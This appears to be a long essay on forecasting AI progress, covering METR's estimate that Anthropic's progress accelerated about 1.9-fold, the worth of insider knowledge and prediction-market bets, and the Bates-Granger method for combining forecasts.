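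METR also found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How much did the private data change the estimate?

A forecaster relying on public scores would have seen much less acceleration. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best public ECI score rose by almost 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's earlier rate of about 15.

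| Evidence | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Best released models from all developers, on the public ECI | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |

The difference between 1.1 and 1.9 can't all be credited to secret models, because the first figure covers every developer while the others cover only Anthropic, and the two indices contain different tasks. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of why the indices diverged, but his best guess was that Anthropic's has more coding and other tasks in which the model acts on its own, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics.

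The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same company's index. Adding the newer models raised the estimate by only 0.2, so a reader who trusted Anthropic's published documentation for Haiku 5.5 could already have known about most of the acceleration.

The newer models were more useful for testing whether Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, as the released models alone might suggest. This matters for forecasting because a forecaster would add a single jump to the old trend and then project progress at the old rate.

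Suppose a company that has been gaining 12 points a year scores 150 in October 2025. In one scenario, it keeps that rate but gains an extra six points in April 2026. In the other, its rate doubles to 24 points a year from October 2025.

| Date | One jump | Faster pace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 162 | 162 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 165 | 168 | 3 |
| October 2026 | 168 | 174 | 6 |

The two explanations predict identical scores in April. A three-point gap in July would be hard to detect from one model because individual scores are so uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Several models that all fit the faster pace would be much stronger evidence. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training its three newest unreleased models between July and October. The predictions start to differ in those months, but outsiders could see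 none of the results.

By a rough estimate, the Mythos jump explains only part of the year's faster progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Mythos, which came two months after Claude Opus 4.6, represented more than eight months of ordinary progress. If Anthropic had kept to its old pace for the other ten months, it would have made about 18 months of progress in the year. METR found about 24, so the other ten months must have brought about 16, or 1.6 times the old pace. Todd's smaller estimate of the jump, about six months of progress, would raise that 16 to about 18.

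This calculation is approximate, partly because 18 months of progress in a year would be a 1.5-fold acceleration, the bottom of METR's confidence interval. A single jump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the AECI scores alone don't quite rule it out.

METR's access probably helped most in explaining the acceleration. From outside, a company that has started adding computing power faster looks much like one whose researchers have become more productive. The first can keep accelerating only if it keeps finding more money and chips, while the second might speed up further with each new model. METR could tell these cases apart using compute records and data on training efficiency, and no amount of public benchmark data would have been a good substitute.

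### What people had expected

METR had not expected this result. Its team thought a marked acceleration in Anthropic's overall progress would be surprising because further improvements get harder to find. Progress also depends heavily on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to speed it up. In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of its researchers, who had just written a paper with seven other economists on how AI might accelerate AI research. The two researchers still considered it an open question whether to expect an acceleration.

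Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range just overlaps with this, but its central estimate is far higher, even counting only the speed-up attributed to AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI systems were as useful as having its employees do everything four times as fast.

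Kwa had come closer in July, when he used code counts to estimate researchers' output, though not the pace of progress.

Mowshowitz was not surprised, and he thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot because of METR's report had made a mistake earlier. He points out that people inside the companies had been saying openly that progress was very fast. His judgment seems too harsh on METR's team, who had sound economic reasons for doubt and had seen Anthropic use a small staff survey badly in an earlier risk report.

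### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. Doubling that to four while compute still contributes one requires three from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She estimates that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and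 AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. She also allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and guesses that after several months at the faster pace, AI must be making researchers about ten times as fast.

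Anthropic's staff had estimated about 12 times in informal polls, and Cotra notes how well the figures match. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because her result depends heavily on how important labour is assumed to be. If algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, giving labour a weight of 50% implies about 6 times as much effective labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. A weight of 70% lowers this to 3.7 times, and a weight of 30% raises it to 21 times. Anthropic has the data to narrow this range, but it redacted the breakdown of its progress between compute, data and algorithms.

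Cotra also warns that the acceleration could compound, since faster researchers would build better models, which would speed them up again. She says a naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck, which supports taking the possibility seriously, but that is one of the findings it was least sure about.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

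Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, which is usually easier than moving ahead of them. Public scores leave some room for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 two years later, an average gain of about 16 points a year. If the company's pace rose by a factor of 1.7 in October 2025, it must have been gaining about 13 points a year before that and 22 afterwards. The later rate is about 1.5 times the industry's usual 15, so catching up could explain some of the acceleration but probably less than half. (The calculation applies a ratio from Anthropic's index to scores on Epoch's, so it is only a rough guide.)

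Catching up also can't explain progress after Anthropic overtook the models it was chasing. Claude Fable 5 held the public record in June 2026, and Rodriguez describes the three internal models as better than any the public has seen. OpenAI and Google may have had stronger unreleased models too, but Anthropic could not simply copy those.

A slow baseline would also exaggerate the acceleration, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Starting the main comparison in March 2024 reduces this problem a little. Epoch found that the public frontier began to move much faster in April 2024, so METR was mostly comparing the past year with a fast period for the industry, not with the slower years before reasoning models.

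The baseline also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is twice the fastest sustained rate the company achieved before AI was contributing much to its research. If that rate was 20% above the average METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 times METR's baseline would be about 1.6 times the policy's. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

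Anthropic's index, like the public one, favours tasks that are easy to check, so METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But METR also found evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. The focus on easily checked tasks is therefore a good reason not to apply the 1.9 figure to all AI capabilities, but it doesn't show that the figure is too high for the tasks it covers.

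Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have sped up progress without any help from AI. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* says increased hiring may have contributed, and METR says it may have given non-AI causes too little weight. According to Rodriguez's summary, METR replied that such causes may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

This reply is strongest against the explanation that there was a single breakthrough, which should produce a jump followed by a return to the old pace. It is weaker against the explanation that hiring sped up, because a company can sustain faster hiring for a year. METR had the headcounts and the records of who had made which advances, so it was in a good position to judge, but readers can't repeat the analysis.

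Finally, METR examined only one company, so its report can't establish that AI progress in general is accelerating once one counts internal models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws that conclusion from the report. OpenAI and Google might show the same pattern, or Anthropic might have gained more than they did from a heavier focus on coding. Until someone examines another developer's unreleased models, a forecaster should treat 1.9 as an estimate for Anthropic and expect the figure for the whole industry to be lower, though not necessarily as low as the 1.1 from public scores.

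### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR freely publish its highest-level conclusions. According to Xataka, the removed material included estimates of acceleration in training, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. The detailed description of what METR had seen was also cut to a summary.

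Anthropic told METR that the missing details could speed up other developers. In the statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish added that this would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

His argument is strongest for the causes of the acceleration. If a rival learned that most of Anthropic's gains came from one part of training, it would know where to spend its own money. The argument is weaker for an overall rate of progress, from which a rival could learn little about how to match it. But KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist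 Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

Mowshowitz also thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, since METR relied on the hidden evidence so heavily. But METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Someone else who read the full report might reasonably have reached a different estimate.

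Readers therefore have to trust METR more for some findings than for others. The public version includes the AECI trend with the unreleased models, so readers who trust Anthropic's scores can judge for themselves whether it looks like a jump or a faster pace. They can't check METR's figure of 80% for AI's share in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Infobae notes that METR itself called this number very uncertain. For the bottlenecks, readers have METR's conclusion and its warning about low confidence, but not the analysis. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

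## How much are inside knowledge and informal contacts worth to an AI forecaster?

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's private data. Few forecasters will get access like that. Most have to rely on rumours, interviews with executives and perhaps a friend at one of the companies, though a few could take a job there.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that what he would learn from working at an AI company would be worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

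### The crystal ball

Shlegeris estimates that he would value learning what employees of a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally learn as much as learning now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now, including rumours. The company staff he has asked tend to give similar answers, though he would like someone to survey them properly.

He asks which option would teach him more that is useful for making AI go well, not which would make his forecasts more accurate. He thinks he misses information about how companies train their models to behave safely the most. Early knowledge of capabilities matters less to him, and technical secrets about algorithms matter least. A forecaster interested only in capabilities might therefore choose a lower n.

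Shlegeris is also unusually well connected. He talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time, and some of them have told him what seemed to be important secrets. The 2.5 months is what a job would add to what he already knows. Someone who reads only published material would gain more from the job. The difference, which Shlegeris doesn't estimate, is roughly what his contacts are worth to him.

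At 15 ECI points a year, his lead converts to:

15 × 2.5/12 = 3.1 points

The table also includes the leads OpenAI's staff had on GPT-4 (seven months) and on the company's first reasoning model (ten months). The last column assumes that time horizons double every four months.

| Lead | Progress in ECI points | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 3.1 | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 8.8 | 3.4 times |
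| 10 months | 12.5 | 5.7 times |

An insider's forecast won't be three points better than an outsider's, though, because the outsider can extend the trend and predict most of those points. The insider's advantage is knowing about recent departures from the trend. If such departures accumulate like random steps, the typical error grows with the square root of the time ahead. For a forecast T months ahead:

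insider's error / outsider's error = √((T − 2.5)/T)

The insider's error is then 59% smaller at three months, 11% smaller at a year and 5% smaller at two years. The assumption is crude, and an insider gains more if the outsider has the growth rate wrong. But the proportional benefit of a fixed lead always shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead.

Even a couple of months' advance knowledge can prevent an embarrassing mistake. In *Hurtling through 2026*, the forecaster describes predicting in mid-January how long AI's 50% time horizon would become that year. By early March the prediction already seemed clearly too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with a horizon of about 12 hours. Someone who could see 2.5 months ahead would have known about this in January, and so, very probably, would an Anthropic employee.

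### What insiders knew early

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. During that time, its staff could see how much better the model was than its predecessors, while outsiders had to guess. The company released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the project behind it, Q*, had existed since at least November 2023, a gap that Shlegeris counts as ten months of secrecy.

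Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. The laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more text. Developers had been building models that were too big for the text they trained them on, so anyone who knew the laws could expect better models for the same money. Even after they were published, Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 still assumed that models would grow without more training data.

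Some secrets are about what doesn't work. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough to produce massive gains in capability. Some scenarios written by outsiders depended on such gains.

OpenAI could even forecast part of GPT-4's performance before it had finished training the model. As its technical report of 2023 explains, the company trained much smaller models by the same methods and fitted a curve to their results:

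L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards c as compute grows. The small models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI said it made this prediction shortly after training began. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in a programming test, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The main error was that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

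Outsiders couldn't have copied OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's performance, because they didn't know its methods well enough to train comparable small models. They also have to take the company's word for when it made the predictions. OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test of reasoning about past decisions, models had done worse as they got bigger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

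These secrets would probably have helped an outside forecaster less than one might expect from how long they were kept. Ho and colleagues' trend line from September 2024 came close to the next year's scores without any special allowance for reasoning models. Someone who had known about o1 ten months early would have understood much better how progress would continue, but might not have predicted its pace any more accurately.

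### What surprised them

The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. They knew what the model could do but had no way of knowing how the public would react.

DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese developer, was much better than most people had expected, including, according to Shlegeris, staff at American AI companies. He has also heard that OpenAI overestimated its competitors, wrongly assuming they already knew about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

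All these errors were about people outside the company. Corporate managers have a similar weakness when the wider economy drives their profits.

### Is 2.5 months too short?

Shlegeris gives a low figure partly because competition now forces companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Anthropic had no plans to release Claude Mythos when he wrote, but it had published test results a month after its staff began using the model. He also doubts that the companies have many important technical secrets, because open-weight models aren't far behind despite having less compute and worse data.

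In comments on Shlegeris's post, readers questioned the second argument. One had the impression that companies kept many trade secrets from the public and shared far more information with each other than with open-source developers, and couldn't reconcile this with the small gap in performance. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output, might explain it. Shlegeris agrees that distillation makes open-weight developers look closer than they are, but it may matter more than he allows. Another reader thought that open-weight models did relatively well on coding and agent tasks because their developers concentrated on those tasks, and suspected that more test questions had leaked into their training data. This reader still agreed that the leading companies owed their position mostly to computing power.

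Another objection concerns long forecasts. Some of a company's staff are already thinking about an approach years before the company knows whether it will work, and most outsiders never see this. Many of the ideas fail, so a list of them is weak evidence, but the commenter found it far more informative than what people post on Twitter. A single figure of 2.5 months doesn't describe this knowledge well, because the knowledge is vague but concerns developments years away.

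An employee can also run experiments and ask colleagues follow-up questions, which nobody can do with a crystal ball. But working at a developer can also make someone a worse forecaster. Staff who are sure they know the secret to some capability may ignore outside research, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups.

### Insiders' forecasts in public

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. A photo caption in a Fortune article, Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025), dropped the "may" and described Amodei as expecting AI to write all code within a year.

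This should have been easy for an insider to forecast. The period was short, and if Amodei meant Anthropic, his own staff could count the code.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was clearly wrong for the industry as a whole. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that this had not happened after six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read the forecast more charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. A little over seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about 90% of merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams. The company average was more like 50%, or one AI-written line for every human-written line, when the forecast required nine.

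Redwood expected the company to need 9 to 15 months in total. Later reports fit this fairly well. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported a claim that Claude had generated more than 90% of the software behind its new versions. Anthropic later gave a figure of more than 80% of merged code in May, which doesn't settle whether the average had passed 90%. John Gruber had saved the forecast to laugh at a year later, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he accepted that AI might well be generating 90% of all new code by then, although much of it was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

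Amodei's range of three to six months has a midpoint of four and a half, so on Redwood's estimate the change took two to three times as long as he expected. Redwood also expresses the error in bits, where one bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened. It reads Amodei as about 65% confident of reaching 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. A rival who gave failure a 75% chance would have gained:

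log₂(0.75/0.35) = 1.1 bits

That is about the margin by which Redwood's writer, who had expected the forecast to fail, thinks he would have beaten Amodei.

Amodei's later comments made the record harder to interpret. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams" when Benioff asked about it. Redwood concluded that people should trust his casual remarks less than specific claims in system cards, which go through more checks. That seems right about false statements, but the checks don't protect readers from omissions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, left out how close the company's estimate was to 2.

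Other dated forecasts are harder to score. Most of those below come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, and the one by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg comes from Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI (2024) | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Miss |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (April 2025) | AI will do perhaps half the development on one project within about a year | Only Meta could score it |
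| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic (2025) | Models will work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | Hit at 50% reliability, miss at 80% |
| OpenAI (2025) | AI will be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 | Hit, though the bar was low |
| OpenAI (2025) | An automated research intern by September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's own definition and measurements |

Schrittwieser's forecast is the most useful one here because an outside organisation measured the result. But he didn't need private information to make it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes on METR's older suite in August 2025. By the end of June 2026, that would grow to 6.8 hours if it doubled every 207 days, METR's long-run rate, or to 14.6 hours if it doubled every four months. His forecast of eight hours is between the two.

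OpenAI's forecast about discoveries came true comfortably, since *Hurtling through 2026* describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems by the summer. Musk has since predicted superintelligence by the end of 2026, and Anthropic expects systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by early 2027, but neither deadline has passed.

Lists of notable predictions are weak evidence of how accurate insiders are in general, because people tend to forget dull predictions. Taylor evaluates twelve forecasts about 2025, by insiders and others. She judges one correct, from the sceptic Gary Marcus, and one partly correct. Nine of the other ten expected too much of AI. Taylor points out that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. By contrast, the AI Digest's 421 forecasters guessed too low on four out of five benchmarks in the same year.

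The distortion can be large even if insiders are unbiased. Suppose a company's staff make forecasts that are correct on average and follow a bell curve, but the public hears only the highest tenth. Those forecasts will be too high by about 1.75 standard deviations on average.

Forecasts can also be hard to grade. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long set of predictions in 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks him down for predicting that leading AI work would become proprietary, but concedes that a narrower reading of his claim remains true. A complete record is better evidence than a selected one, and the State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But its 48% hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were, and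 the report's team both chose the questions and graded the answers.

A better test would compare insiders and outsiders on the same questions, but nobody seems to have done this properly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* has no breakdown by employer. Studies of experts come closest, although most experts don't work at a leading AI company. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions about AI and several other risks. But according to Sarma and colleagues, machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's competition had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept guessing too low. Technical knowledge can evidently help on AI benchmarks, but most of it is public.

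### Betting on inside information

Insiders can also reveal what they know by betting. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Someone who knows the event will happen can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Outsiders can then learn something from the price without knowing who is buying. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says Polymarket and its rival Kalshi have courted people with inside information for this reason.

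OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose the trades, but Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all related to events at OpenAI. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes 13 new accounts that bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser. Analysts also noticed coordinated bets before the launches of GPT-5 and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. These patterns don't prove insider trading, since anyone who searches enough accounts after an event will find some that were merely lucky.

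The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. If the allegations are true, he earned 44% in seven weeks, which was possible only because the prices didn't already reflect what he knew. His bets concerned Google's list of the year's most-searched names, however, not AI capabilities (Reuters, *US charges Google engineer with insider trading on Polymarket*, 2026).

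Researchers have found signs of informed trading on a much larger scale. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) cites studies that document hundreds of millions of dollars in anomalous profits, on subjects from military operations to company announcements. Measuring how much private information reached a particular price is harder. Of the 18 markets on the conflict between the United States and Iran that the paper examined, only one met all the requirements for this measurement. *ForesightFlow*, a 2026 paper on the same method, notes that commercial trackers show which accounts have traded well in the past but don't turn this into signals about the future.

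These markets have so far shown little that helps forecast capabilities. The known AI cases concern launches and announcements, and in the best-described one the bets were placed only hours beforehand. Such bets can improve a forecast of the next day's news, but they don't reveal much about how capable models will be next year. Firing and prosecuting insiders who bet should make the markets fairer, but if it deters other insiders from betting, prices will contain less private information.

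### Friends and rumours

Conversation can provide information that isn't available from any market. A friend at a company may know that a training run disappointed people or that researchers are excited about a new method. Shlegeris says he often hears great gossip about one company from friends at another.

But companies don't tell every employee everything. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. If she closes 60% of it and tells a friend half of her inside knowledge, the friend closes only 30%. She also knows much less about rival companies, where the most important development may be happening.

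An informal contact is also selective about what she passes on. Researchers Shlegeris knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Loyal employees can mislead people without lying, by sharing good news more readily than bad.

Insiders can also be sincerely mistaken. At a conference called The Curve, an Anthropic employee claimed that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research now considers this straightforwardly false, and it reached its own estimate partly through private discussions with other Anthropic employees. Redwood also believes that some misconceptions that flatter Anthropic persist among its staff because its leaders don't correct them.

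Rumours are especially misleading when several people repeat the same one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a company will release a major model this quarter, which is odds of 1 to 4. He then hears a rumour that is three times as likely if the release is coming as if it isn't:

- One rumour raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.
- Three independent rumours raise them to 27 to 4, a probability of 87%.
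- Three versions of one person's story leave the probability at 43%.

The last case must be common in a small industry whose members go to the same parties and read the same posts. A forecaster can ask each person how they know, but people who have broken a confidence often won't answer. Experiments suggest that people give information more weight when they believe it is secret, so a forecaster may overrate a rumour even after tracing it to a single source.

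### When the lead grows

Shlegeris expected the insiders' lead to shrink at first, as competition forced companies to release models faster, and then perhaps to grow a lot. By November 2026, the lead showed signs of growing at Anthropic, which had still not released Model 2 more than three months after training it. A rough calculation from public scores suggests that Anthropic was improving by about 22 ECI points a year. If so, a three-month delay was equivalent to 5.5 points, compared with only 3.1 points for Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months at the usual industry pace.

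Learning about AI progress early becomes more valuable as that progress speeds up, even if companies become no more secretive. Shlegeris warns that two months of advance knowledge could cover far more once AI is speeding up AI research.

New training methods also lengthen insiders' lead, because a company has good reason to hide a method its rivals haven't tried, as OpenAI had with o1. Outsiders can't see that a model has improved until it is released, and they may need longer to learn whether the improvement came from more computing power or from a method other companies can copy.

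The advantage of inside knowledge could grow most if one company pulls well ahead, perhaps because its own models are accelerating its research. That company would face less pressure to release its best model and could keep using it internally. A friend at any other company would know little about the most capable systems. The leader's public products might also reveal less than they used to, because companies increasingly sell finished tools, such as research assistants and coding agents, which make it harder to see what the underlying model can do.

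Regulation or pressure from employees could instead lead developers to disclose more. Shlegeris mentions the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires, though outside forecasters can't read them. He worries that gossip might become scarce too, just when being two months behind would matter most.

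## How should public trends, disclosures and private reports be combined?

An insider's lead of two or three months is small compared with what anyone can predict by extending the public trend. For most targets, it therefore makes sense to start from the trend and treat everything else as a correction:

1. Name the target and the date.
2. Extend a public trend to that date, with an interval based on past errors.
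3. Check that the index behind the trend still works.
4. Correct for the delay between internal and public models.
5. Adjust for disclosures and private reports, according to how reliable and independent they are.

### Setting up the public forecast

A usable target might be the highest ECI score of any released model on 31 May 2027, as given in the first edition of the index Epoch publishes after that date. Vaguer wording can harm a forecast more than poor data can. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of experts in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Asking about the same definition in different ways also shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years.

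A forecaster can find the interval by picking several past dates, fitting the trend using only the data from before each one, and forecasting the same distance ahead. The typical error, s, is the square root of the average squared error. The forecaster can use a similar test to choose the shape of the trend. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, and two separate straight lines did best on three of its four measures.

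The past errors need to come from the same kind of forecast. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods on 38 language models. They then used release dates to predict how highly people would rate future models in head-to-head comparisons, and those ratings to predict scores on agent benchmarks. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, but the record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. They had warned that the forecast might be too low. The backtest used a general leaderboard of language models, so it couldn't show how large the errors would be on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test with faulty questions.

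If the index shows the warning signs described in the section on failing benchmarks, the forecaster should switch to another index or widen the interval.

### Making the sources comparable

Suppose the best released model scores 167 on the ECI and the frontier gains 15 points a year. Extending that trend gives a score of 174.5 in six months. An insider then tells the forecaster to expect 178.

The 3.5-point difference equals 2.8 months of progress, which is close to insiders' usual lead. The insider may be thinking of the model her company will be using internally by then. If so, her tip agrees with the public trend, and adjusting the forecast would be a mistake. The forecaster should ask which model she means before calculating any adjustment.

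He should also ask which scale she is using. An Anthropic employee might quote the AECI, whose scores aren't comparable with those on the public ECI. "About three months ahead of the trend" is safer to pass on than a raw score.

The dates of sources also matter. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested how well AI agents built on eight leading models could forecast events. Looking up documents improved every model's accuracy, and the best agents did about as well as the market consensus. Their three main errors were preferring unofficial reports to newer official statements, following a consensus that proved wrong, and applying correct evidence to the wrong case. People may make these errors less often, but a rumour about a release date is clearly worth little once the company has announced a different one. Official statements about sensitive numbers deserve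 less weight, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" showed.

### How much weight should a tip get?

Suppose the insider does mean a released model. The economists Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 how to combine two forecasts like these. Their method assumes that both are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, gives the derivation. If the first forecast gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

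w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the typical errors of the two forecasts and r is the correlation between their errors. The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

In the example, let the trend's typical error be 2 points and the insider's be 4.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the tip | Combined forecast | Typical error |
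|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 175.2 | 1.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 174.9 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 174.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 173.9 | 1.93 |

The trend alone has a typical error of 2, and even a tip with a completely independent error reduces that by only about a tenth. If the errors of the tip and the trend have a correlation of 0.5, the tip doesn't reduce the error at all.

An insider's forecast can add no information to the public trend even when the correlation between their errors is only 0.5 and much of her error is her own. This happens if she reads the same benchmarks as everyone else, extends the same trend and adds a hunch unrelated to the outcome. Her error is then the trend's error plus unrelated noise, which makes the correlation exactly s₁/s₂, or 0.5.

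Insiders will often be in a similar position. They see the same leaderboards as outsiders, and their internal tests are also biased towards tasks with checkable answers. If a new training method unexpectedly raises everyone's scores, the insider's forecast and one based on the public trend can both be too low.

When the correlation is above 0.5, the formula gives the tip a negative weight, which means moving the forecast away from it. This is correct only if the forecaster knows the correlation precisely, and he almost never will. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites work in which ruling out negative weights gave results at least as accurate as a simple average. Treating a negative weight as zero is the sensible choice here.

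News stories that share a source count only once as evidence. Infobae, The Indian Express, Scripps News and ETV Bharat all relied on METR's report about Anthropic, so a forecaster who read all four had one piece of evidence. McCandlish's comment that many of METR's conclusions matched his own adds a little, but he was also judging Anthropic's data.

### Why simple averages do so well

The Bates–Granger formula gives the best weights when the forecaster knows the size and correlation of the errors. With real data, it is often less accurate than a simple average, which weights every forecast equally. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Wang and colleagues describe a competition with 100,000 data series in which a simple average of several methods ranked third on the yearly series. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the Bates–Granger weights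 as performing poorly in practice.

The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, and mistakes in those estimates reduce accuracy more than the better weights improve it. Suppose a forecaster has ten past pairs of forecasts and finds no correlation between their errors. The true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.63. In the example, the right weight on the tip could then be anywhere from 0.30 to −0.10.

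Bates and Granger suggested ignoring correlations between forecast errors when they are hard to estimate. Later studies found that this usually worked better than trying to account for them. More data would help, but Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that it does so reliably only when the process producing the errors stays the same. An insider's errors from before reasoning models existed may be little help in predicting her errors now.

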